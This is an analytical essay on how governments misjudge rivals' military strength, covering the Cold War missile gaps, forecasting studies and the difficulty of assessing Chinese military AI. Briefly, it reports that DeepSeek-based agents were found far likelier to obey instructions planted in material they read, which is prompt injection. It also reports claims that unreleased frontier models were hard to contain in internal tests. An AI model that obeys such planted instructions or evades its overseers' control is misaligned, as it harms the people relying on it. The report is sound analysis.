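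If leaders had instead made the mistake in only ten of the 100 crises, including the same four that led to war, 40% of those ten would have ended in war, compared with about 7% of the rest. That would be strong evidence that misjudging weapons raises the risk of war. The ten wars are the same in both examples, so a historian can tell the examples apart only by also counting how often leaders made the mistake in crises that ended peacefully.

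European armies already believed that attackers had the advantage during the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911 and the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, but none of these led to a great-power war. Armenia's leaders were confident for most of the 26 years between their victory and their defeat. In both cases the belief may have made war more likely, but it doesn't explain why war came when it did.

Crises in which a government overestimated its rival and quietly gave way are harder to find, because without a battle the government may never learn that it was wrong. Britain's fear of German bombing in 1938 is unusually well documented, and historians can check how accurate it was only because Germany bombed Britain two years later.

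## How well states have judged their rivals' strength

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, so for most of the Cold War nobody could test American estimates of Soviet strength the way the bombing of 1940 tested British forecasts. Researchers can now check many of the American estimates because the CIA has declassified them and some Soviet records have become available.

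### The bomber gap and the missile gap

From 1955 to 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers able to reach the United States, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers. The agencies knew too little about Soviet aircraft production and misjudged what Soviet planners would want. The supposed "bomber gap" caused a public outcry, but by 1958 the CIA had discredited it, partly by studying aircraft factories with the help of U-2 spy planes.

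The next error was larger. Until the spring of 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. In August the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The agencies then brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, and in December they estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, when they actually had four. The test and the satellite were evidence that the Soviets could build such a missile, but gave analysts little indication of how many they would build. Soviet leaders had in fact decided to wait for a better model.

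US intelligence agencies generally shared their information about Soviet missiles but still disagreed. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble. Air Force intelligence thought the missile already worked and that the Soviets were rapidly deploying it. As late as June 1961, it estimated that the Soviets could have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number they didn't reach until 1971. Fearon attributes disagreement between people with the same information to bounded rationality, and the missile gap is a clear example within one government.

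Garthoff attributes the missile gap mainly to missing information and a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. They hardly considered that the Soviet Union might respond to whatever the United States built against the supposed threat.

American estimates were also sometimes far too low. They put Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers, which threatened Europe and American bases there, at less than half the eventual number. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross the ocean and assumed that Soviet planners did too, an error known as mirror-imaging.

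### Missile accuracy and the "window of vulnerability"

Satellite photographs ended American fears of a missile gap in 1961. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) explains that by the 1970s the United States knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but found it much harder to assess what they could do. The Soviets were fitting several separately aimed warheads to each missile. If those warheads were accurate enough, they could destroy American ICBMs in their underground silos. Accuracy depends on a missile's guidance system, which a satellite can't photograph.

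Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half its warheads would land. Small differences in this radius can greatly change how many silos survive an attack. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres, and an attacker fires two at each of 1,000 silos. If misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance that one warhead fails is 0.5 raised to the power (300 / radius)². With a radius of 250 metres, each warhead fails 37% of the time and about 136 silos survive. With a radius of 400 metres, each fails 68% of the time and about 459 survive.

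In 1974, US intelligence agencies agreed that the new Soviet missiles had an error radius of about 470 metres at best. Two years later Team B, a government-appointed panel reassessing the evidence, challenged this figure, and later estimates generally used about 400 metres. Soviet records put the true figure at 650 to 700 metres, so the revision made the estimate less accurate. In October 1977 the Soviets began testing upgraded versions. American analysts estimated their error radius at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, who had the test results, put it at 350 to 400.

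In 1981 American intelligence estimated that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80% of the silos it attacked, and that the share would rise to about 90% by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that Soviet forces barely reached the level estimated for 1981 in 1991.

Many American experts and politicians feared a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, during which the Soviet Union could use its nuclear advantage to put pressure on the United States. This fear helped build support for the MX missile, the Trident II missile and, eventually, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Critics pointed out at the time that a Soviet first strike would be too complicated and uncertain to try. American submarines and bombers would also have survived to retaliate. The error contributed to an arms build-up, but no war followed.

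In 1985, when the build-up was well under way, American intelligence revised its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the upgraded missiles, from about 220 metres to about 390. The new figure agrees with the Soviet records.

Podvig's evidence is limited because most of it comes from the papers of one Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev. The missiles also flew about 6,300 kilometres in the tests, but would have flown 8,000 to 9,000 in a real attack. They would probably have been less accurate over the longer distance, in which case the American error was even larger.

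| What American analysts estimated | Estimate | Actual figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy bombers (1955–57 estimates) | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Medium bombers by 1958 | About 700 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961 (December 1957 estimate) | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers (February 1960 estimate) | 250 | 709 in 1964 |
| Accuracy of the upgraded ICBMs | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
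| Pressure that hardened Soviet silos could withstand, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 or more | At most 1,500 |

Satellites can photograph the missiles a country has but not the ones it plans to build, so they left some questions about numbers open. In 1981 and 1982, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500.

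Military AI is hard for rivals to assess, as missile guidance was, and its tests may be even harder to observe. American radar stations near the Soviet Union could track missile tests, yet American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were still wrong for years. An army can test an update to its recognition software indoors, where foreign radar cannot detect the test.

### Soviet attempts to look stronger

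Soviet leaders encouraged some of these mistakes. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the air force reportedly flew the same small group of heavy bombers past foreign observers more than once, making the fleet look much bigger. After Sputnik, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Such bluffs probably added to the errors without being their main cause, because the agencies knew so little and were so ready to assume the worst.

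Khrushchev also sometimes told the truth about Soviet strength. In January 1960 he announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men and that he would cut them by a third. The American estimate at the time was 4,325,000. Some people at the CIA thought Khrushchev might be right, and its director, Allen Dulles, ordered a review. When the CIA pressed the American military services to justify their figures in detail, they often couldn't, and in May the intelligence agencies accepted Khrushchev's number as "substantially correct".

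Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force but reported his troop numbers honestly, and the Americans couldn't tell from his word alone which claim to believe. As in Fearon's model, they needed evidence he didn't control.

The bluff about missiles also didn't win the Soviet Union much. In December 1960, US Air Force intelligence warned that within 24 months Soviet leaders might feel strong enough to make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that time, but the Soviet Union backed down, and Garthoff argues that the crisis arose from Soviet weakness.

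### Scoring real intelligence judgments

The bomber and missile gaps are famous because they were intelligence failures, so they are a poor guide to how often analysts are wrong. Some researchers have measured this by scoring the accuracy of large sets of real judgments.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines close to 200 assessments that American agencies made between 1957 and 1966 of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of those that Miller could test were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. The study covers a single decade and tests judgments about what governments wanted, not how well their weapons worked.

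In a larger study, *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes. A forecaster who gave every event the same probability would explain none of the variance, and one who gave 100% to everything that happened and 0% to everything else would explain all of it. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* contrasts the 76% figure with much weaker results in earlier research.

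Mandel and Barnes also looked at calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. If such analysts give 100 events a 70% chance each, perhaps 85 will happen. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* notes that analysts have been underconfident in experiments too, and that their training warns them almost exclusively about overconfidence. It argues that such warnings may simply make analysts hedge more, which makes their assessments less useful to leaders.

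American reports are harder to score because they often express likelihood in words. Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked analysts to read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied, then compared those estimates with forecasts from a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies and found that the market was more accurate. Mandel objected that the readers' estimates closely followed their own opinions, so the study may not have measured the reports' accuracy. If trained analysts can't agree on what a report implies, a president may read more certainty into it than its writers intended.

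Canadian and American analysts did much better in these studies than the bomber and missile gaps would suggest. One likely reason is that they got feedback on their forecasts. An analyst who predicts that a government will fall within a year soon finds out whether the prediction was right and can learn from the result. American analysts got no such correction on missile accuracy, and their estimate moved further from the truth after 1976. Analysts assessing a rival's AI will probably get no correction either until there is a war.

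Officials who make judgments on their own may also do worse than analysts whose reports go through review. Overconfidence was the main problem in the over 60,000 judgments that Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) collected from nearly 2,000 national security officials.

In *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, Irajpanah (2023) used software to analyse the tone and topics of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the American intelligence agencies' joint assessments, to gauge how uncertain the analysts felt. Bargaining theories imply that a much weaker or stronger adversary should create more uncertainty than an equal one. Irajpanah found that the analysts were at least as uncertain about equal adversaries, and saw them as more threatening. The study can't show whether the analysts were right, and software that scores wording may confuse an alarming subject with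 an uncertain one.

### Uncertainty and the frequency of conflict

If hidden strength causes wars, conflict should be more common where governments know less about each other's forces. Nobody has records of what most governments believed, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable things that should rise and fall with uncertainty. Gartzke argues that researchers seldom know the facts that decided an individual war, which is a reason to treat all these proxies with caution.

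Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, ask why some countries' military power is harder to estimate than others'. They measure uncertainty using published estimates of national military capabilities, and argue that uncertainty depends on both the country and its strategic surroundings. Their measures bear more directly than most proxies on how well states judge their rivals' strength. But governments have secret information that published estimates leave out, and these estimates are likely to be more accurate for troops and equipment than for software.

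Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, find that greater uncertainty is associated with less conflict. They calculate how hard a war's outcome is to predict, based on how power is distributed among all the states that might join. The outcome is hardest to predict when several states are about equally strong, because any of them could change it. For example, if A would have a 90% chance of beating B alone but only a 40% chance if a third state helped B, A has a reason to be careful even if B is weak.

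The study takes its conflict data from a standard record of militarised disputes between states and controls for other influences such as alliances, shared borders and rivalry. When uncertainty across the international system rises from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6% to 9.7%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire*. The expected number of conflicts a year falls from around 11 to less than one.

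The first result is a drop of about 38% and the second a drop of more than 90%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model. Within regions, the number of conflicts falls to about a quarter, but the effect on the probability of conflict isn't statistically significant in some versions.

The finding is consistent with the bargaining model, in which two states that agree on the odds can settle even if each is equally likely to win a war. The distribution of power among states doesn't show whether governments disagree about the odds or keep secrets from each other. Bas and Schub's result supports the idea that AI could make governments more cautious if it made wars harder for everyone to predict.

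### Spy satellites and serious disputes

Technology has also reduced uncertainty about rivals' strength. Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, wrote in the foreword to *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996) that better knowledge of Soviet forces made crises more stable and the arms race cheaper than it might have been. This was the CIA's view of its own work, and it concerned only one rivalry.

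*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compares how often pairs of states had disputes with high casualties from 1950 to 2010, with and without reconnaissance satellites. These disputes were significantly less likely if either state in a pair had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. The result holds after controlling for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

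Gartzke and Early explain it mainly by the loss of surprise. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but a state can't easily hide an army from a satellite, even if it knows the satellite is there. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they add that the advantage satellites give tends to produce concessions instead of war because everyone knows about it. A secret break-in to an enemy's network is more tempting to use in an attack.

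Owning a satellite is only a rough proxy for being well informed, because allies share images and governments have been able to buy them since about 2000. For most of the period, the owners were also a few rich and powerful states, several with nuclear weapons, so the statistics may not fully separate the effect of the satellites from the effects of other things these states had in common.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a useful test of the explanation. A few weeks before it began, Gartzke and Early wrote in Good Authority that satellites had made the Russian build-up impossible to hide. They suggested that President Putin might hesitate because, without surprise, Russia would need such a large invasion. After Russia invaded, they responded in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. This response is reasonable because their claim is statistical.

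The invasion also fits the history of Soviet missiles. Satellites recorded where Russian forces were massing, but Western experts still badly overestimated how well those forces would fight. Early and Gartzke's finding is therefore reassuring about surprise attacks by large armies, but much less so about forces whose strength depends on software.

### Estimating what leaders believed

In *Uncertainty and International Conflict*, Alam tries to avoid choosing a single proxy for uncertainty. Alam models conflict as the result of two processes, one that produces information problems and another that produces commitment problems. Researchers can see whether a conflict began, but not which process was responsible. The model estimates how variables affect each process and produces a measure of uncertainty as a by-product.

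The project could help distinguish a war caused by uncertainty about a rival's strength from an attack by a state that correctly expects to fall behind. But its estimates depend on assumptions about which variables contribute to which kind of war. A rival's rapid adoption of AI could contribute to both, because it makes the current balance of power harder to judge and changes the future one. The model also infers uncertainty partly from where conflicts occurred, so its estimates can't serve as independent proof that uncertainty caused those conflicts.

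In *Are You Certain*, Schub measures how certain officials were about an opponent's military, using declassified documents from Cold War crises that involved the United States. Greater certainty made war less likely when the available information justified it, but could make war more likely when leaders and advisers were more certain than their information allowed. Schub finds that unjustified certainty was most common when leaders had no combat experience, and when the people who ran the country's diplomacy had no part in making the estimates.

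This evidence on misplaced certainty is unusually direct, but it comes from one country's crises. Officials may also write more confidently than they feel when they want a president to act.

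## How analysts assess a rival's AI-enabled forces

To judge the military balance, analysts have to consider both sides. Net assessment does this by examining how their forces, doctrines and weaknesses would interact in a conflict, while an ordinary intelligence estimate covers only the foreign side. American leaders could not have determined who was stronger from even a perfect estimate of Soviet missile accuracy, because the United States also had submarines that those missiles couldn't hit.

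### How net assessment works

Analysts begin a net assessment by choosing a specific war scenario, because having better AI does not by itself give a country a military advantage. Suppose country A wants to know how useful its drones would be against country B. If B tries to land troops on an island, the drones may decide the outcome. If B blockades the island from beyond the drones' range, they will be useless, however good their software is.

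Analysts next work out how the forces would interact. In the earlier example, 480 of A's 600 drones get through weak jamming, but only 30 get through strong jamming. An analyst would have to study both the drones and the jammers to arrive at either number.

Analysts also look for trends and for asymmetries, meaning differences that one side can exploit. Suppose A has 600 drones and updates them twice a year, and B needs one month to adapt its jammers to each new version. A then has 480 effective drones for two months of the year and 30 for the other ten, and B can choose to sail during those ten months. If A updated the same 600 drones every month and B needed two months to respond, B would never catch up.

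The last step is to assess how the rival sees the balance, since the rival will act on its own view. If B's admirals judge strength mainly by counting ships, better recognition software in A's drones won't deter them. One way to learn how they judge it is to study how the rival's officers were taught to think about war. The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) lists the institute's past work for the Pentagon's net assessment office, including a 2003 study of Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine. In another study, the institute tried to measure the value of situational awareness, which is close to measuring what AI for intelligence analysis is worth in battle.

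### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment dates from 1973, when Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed to create it. Andrew Marshall, its first director, developed its method and ran the office until 2015. Andrew Krepinevich, a former staff member, writes in the Hudson Institute's *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* that the office's job was to give the defense secretary independent assessments of the competition with the Soviet Union. These covered where the competition stood, where it was heading, and the problems and opportunities that might follow.

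Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) calls Marshall's way of comparing forces "innovative and somewhat mysterious" and notes that the office's influence often depended on the director's relationship with the defense secretary. Donald Rumsfeld, for example, relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. Because so much of the work was secret, outsiders can't score the office's judgments as researchers have scored Canadian intelligence forecasts.

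On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. His memo reassigned all the office's employees and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the same day that the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities, as Bertuca (2025) reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, argues that the closure would turn the Pentagon's attention to short-term priorities, leave it worse at analysing Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely.

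The office's present status is unclear. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored it in a downgraded form. But the Department of Defense (2026) still puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in a list of senior officials dated 5 August. Both could be accurate if the office is working again but its director no longer ranks among the Pentagon's senior officials. Neither source indicates how much work the office now does on Chinese AI.

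### From chips to fighting power

The hardest part of a net assessment of an AI-enabled force is using what foreigners can observe to judge how the force would fight. The evidence is best for what they can observe directly and worst for how the force would behave in combat.

| Link in the chain | What a foreign analyst can observe | What usually stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Satellite images, purchase notices, smuggling cases | Computing power rented abroad; what the chips are doing |
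| Models | Tests of released models | Unreleased models and military versions |
| Military software | Published papers, tenders, official statements | Which projects left the laboratory, and how well they work |
| Trained units | Exercises, articles in military journals | How well crews understand the software, and how far they trust it |
| Performance in a given fight | Past wars, if there are any | The result against a different enemy |

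Errors build up from step to step. Suppose an analyst could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, in either direction, at each of the four steps between links. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.25. If all four are in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 5. Errors are all in the same direction when an analyst assumes the worst at every step, as American analysts did before the missile gap.

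### Counting China's chips

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published the fullest recent official account of China's AI hardware in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the commission found that Chinese-made processors still lag American ones and that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants Nvidia's advanced chips for AI-enabled weapons.

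Some of the evidence comes from Chinese procurement records. According to a Taiwanese news article by 吳 (2026), *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, PLA-linked units repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for purposes including cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently bought H200 chips and rented computing power. The US congressional commission whose annual report the article covers called the overall gap in computing power considerable and attributed it mainly to US export controls.

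A purchase notice for chips is good evidence that a unit wanted them but weaker evidence that they arrived, and it can't show whether anybody built something useful with them. The most sensitive purchases may never appear in public records.

An analyst who counted only the data centres in China would also miss the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use remotely in Malaysia and elsewhere. In the week of the commission's report, Washington issued rules to close this loophole. Estimates of how many restricted chips reach China also seem to conflict. Nvidia says that export controls have largely shut it out of the Chinese market for AI data centres, while Reuters found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling could explain part of the difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Pentagon believes smuggling networks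 have probably supplied American semiconductors to DeepSeek and Huawei, for projects that may matter to the military.

Even an exact count of a rival's chips could mislead analysts. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by USCC researchers, points out that open models reduce the computing power a country needs to put AI to use. China can deploy such models across its factories, collect data from them and improve its systems, with less and less need for the best hardware. The paper concludes that controls on the chips used for training may not stop China from gaining advantages rooted in its physical economy. A chip shortage probably limits China most in training the largest models and least in software for small drones, which has to run on small chips anyway.

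### How far behind are Chinese models?

Models are the one link that outsiders can test directly, because Chinese companies release many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The two figures come from different dates and methods, so cybersecurity doesn't explain all of the difference, but an analyst assessing network attacks should give more weight to the second.

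The gap looks smaller still on a third measure, the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 2.7% in 2026, compared with 17% in 2023, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026). Elbaum attributes much of the narrowing to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. The developer only has to be able to question the stronger model, and doing this is much cheaper than working everything out from scratch.

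None of these figures measures military strength. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing in war, because armed forces take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage. If American models were six months ahead, but American forces took 36 months to get a model into trained units and Chinese forces took 24, Chinese units would have the better software. They would be using the equivalent of American models from 30 months ago, while American units would be using models from 36 months ago. Some software can be fielded faster, though, such as the small applications that US Transportation Command built during the war with Iran.

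Comparisons of public American and Chinese models also leave out the most powerful models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If Chinese developers have nothing similar, the American lead is larger than any public test can show. But Axios also reported that the companies found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests, so their usefulness to an army is doubtful.

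Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside AI companies and to get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before the public does. This early access would make comparisons of public models an even worse guide to the military balance, because a Chinese analyst testing the latest American release would be studying a model the Pentagon had already had for months.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

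Benchmark scores rank AI systems, but a military analyst usually wants to know what a system could do to a particular target. *Red Lines*, a 2026 assessment of systems from seven leading Chinese developers, argues for judging the systems by what they can do and "not just how far behind they are". It finds that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. It tested how easily an attacker could hijack the agents by planting instructions in the material they read. Analysts could count this as a possible Chinese weakness in a net assessment. If a PLA headquarters used a DeepSeek agent to sort intercepted messages, an enemy might be able to take control of it by sending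 the right message. The test can't show whether the PLA uses such agents, or whether its engineers have already fixed the problem in a military version.

A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* accepts that distillation keeps Chinese developers behind, but argues that even a steady gap of six to nine months becomes a concern once models pass certain capability thresholds. For example, a Chinese model that can break into most company networks is dangerous even if an American model could do the same nine months earlier, though defenders would have had those nine months to find and patch the weaknesses.

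### Official assessments of Chinese military AI

The Department of Defense reports to Congress every year on China's armed forces. In the edition published in December 2025, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), officials wrote that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with leading American language models during 2024. The officials listed three military uses for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring false content for influence campaigns. They also wrote that China kept investing in AI for uncrewed systems and for collecting and analysing intelligence. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the main passages.

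Most of the Pentagon's assessment of AI in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) concerns what the PLA could do. According to the Pentagon, China's policy of military-civil fusion, which ties private companies and universities to military research, gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems". The Pentagon gives no figure for how often the PLA has done so or how well the results work. The assessment covered 2024 but came out at the end of 2025, when at least some of the models it discussed were out of date.

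Chinese doctrine gives some idea of what the PLA wants to build. The PLA's goal is "intelligentised warfare", in which it would use AI throughout its weapons, command and logistics. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* describes a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI combines data from many sources to find weak points in an enemy's systems and guide precision strikes against them. CEPA notes that this is hard because the PLA would have to collect, transmit and process a vast amount of information during a war.

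Exercises might show how well a rival's AI-enabled forces work, but the rival chooses the conditions and controls most of the publicity. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon's finding that China used official accounts and fake Taiwanese ones to exaggerate the PLA's capabilities during its exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024. Analysts also have almost no evidence of how the PLA performs in combat, since China last fought a major war in 1979.

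### What Chinese military writers think

Chinese military experts write a good deal about the PLA's difficulties in developing and fielding AI. Sam Bresnick examined dozens of Chinese-language journal articles to study these difficulties for CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The report warns that outsiders can hardly establish where either the Chinese or the U.S. military stands, let alone compare the two directly. Bresnick told Lawfare that Americans worry about China catching up, while Chinese experts worry that China is still behind and that the gap may be widening. They doubt that China can build every part of an AI kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. But they hope to use AI to leapfrog the United States in the longer run.

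More recently, Chinese researchers have expressed a similar fear about nuclear weapons, that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles before China can retaliate. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by Chris Buckley of The New York Times. Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

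If these writers reflect what Chinese leaders believe, each side may be overrating the other, which is the opposite of mutual optimism. Suppose A and B each think they have only a 40% chance of winning, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A would accept any share above 0.3, and B would let A keep up to 0.7. The range of deals both would accept is then twice as wide as if they agreed on the odds.

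Pessimism is also dangerous in the nuclear case, because it can encourage a state to build more missiles or to launch them on warning. China has about 620 warheads, and forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Fear of American AI may be only a small part of the reason for this build-up, much of which began before the recent advances in AI. Edward Geist argues that AI may help the side hiding its missiles, in which case Chinese researchers could be too pessimistic.

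Published articles are an uncertain guide to what Chinese leaders believe. Military researchers in any country have reason to stress threats and shortages, because both can bring in funding. Chinese censors also decide what appears in print, and authors know that Americans read it. But complaints about particular technical problems, such as a missing part of the kill chain, seem more trustworthy than general claims about the military balance, because they have little propaganda value.

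### Is this another missile gap?

Many Americans argue that China would win the AI race if the United States slowed its development. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that this misreads Beijing's capabilities. *Do We Have an AI Gap*, a trade-press commentary, adds that talk of a "gap" rallies support and conveniently justifies larger AI budgets, as it did for missiles.

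China's shortage of computing power and the complaints of its own military experts support Vagle's argument. China may also have different goals for AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are trying to put AI to use rather than reach artificial general intelligence (Chan (2026)). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy.

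Others think the comparison with missiles understates the danger. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril. The United States could have caught up with a Soviet lead in missiles by building more, but Brose argues that a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps its owner build still better AI. Brose's company sells autonomous weapons, so he has an interest in the argument.

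So far the trailing country has stayed within months of the leader, which counts against Brose's argument. But distillation helped it keep up, and distillation works only if the follower can query the leader's models. If American companies kept their best models to themselves and used them to build the next ones, Chinese developers would lose that help. Brose's argument would then apply mainly to China. Its leaders would fear permanent decline, and that fear can make a preventive attack look worthwhile.

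CNAS (2026), introducing *Red Lines*, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to American security. This is compatible with much of Vagle's argument, since China could be well behind in the AI race and still have systems that can do a lot of damage.

The comparison with the missile gap fits military software and trained units better than it fits AI models. In 1957 no American analyst could inspect a Soviet missile, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, so the claim that Chinese models are close behind is much better supported than the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles was. Like Sputnik, an impressive new Chinese model is good evidence of what the country's engineers can build but poor evidence of what its armed forces have in service.

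Analysts who focus on the race for the best model could also repeat the mirror-imaging that led American agencies to underestimate Soviet medium-range forces. In the Taiwan Strait, recognition software on thousands of cheap drones might matter more than the best model, and China could build those drones without Nvidia's best chips.

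## What wargames and surveys of officials show

In a crisis over Taiwan, American leaders would have to act without knowing how well China's military AI works. Researchers can use wargames to study whether better information might change such decisions. They can put every player in the same crisis and tell only half of them what the rival's AI can do, which allows a comparison that can't be made in a real crisis.

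### Players who knew little about the rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment from early 2023. Its 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but only one learned how far Purple had built AI into its forces and government. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

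The players didn't know that Purple would escalate whatever they did. In the first round, each picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). In the second, Purple fired 40 cruise missiles at bases in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple struck Green's own airfields, ports and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

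On most measures the two groups didn't differ significantly. They combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves in similar ways, and their responses were about equally severe on average. They targeted similar parts of Purple's military network and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. CSIS concludes that AI isn't inherently escalatory.

The two groups differed notably in the first and last rounds. In the first, level 3 responses made up 36% of the informed group's choices (14) and 60% of the uninformed group's (23). CSIS interprets these mid-level responses as probes of Purple's capabilities and resolve. In the last round, the uninformed players chose stronger conventional strikes, while the informed players preferred limited ones that left Purple a way out. The last-round difference was the only statistically significant one.

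The uninformed players began with more diplomacy than the informed group, and they thought both countries would be safer if each understood the other's AI. But after Purple attacked Green directly, they argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a stronger response would make up for what they didn't know.

An experiment this small can't show that knowing about a rival's AI makes no difference. Even if 60% of uninformed leaders but only 30% of informed ones would order a strong response, researchers with 14 or 15 players in each group would miss that difference about two times in three.

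The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If the information about AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The result on probing is weaker still. The 36% and 60% are shares of responses, so a single player who liked probing could count three times. Level 3 is also only one of six levels, and the groups' overall severity didn't differ significantly. Because the players discussed the crisis together, one persuasive person could also have swayed everyone else in the room.

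Another weakness of the design is that the informed players learned that the two sides' AI was roughly balanced, so they may have held back because they felt safe rather than because they had more information. Players who learned that Purple was far ahead would have been just as well informed but might have reacted quite differently. CSIS recommends further games with several levels of AI, more players and more people from outside the United States.

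The experiment still suggests how ignorance could be dangerous. If country B doesn't know whether the drones defending country A's island work, it might send a few ships close to the island to see how the drones react. A might mistake the probe for the start of an invasion.

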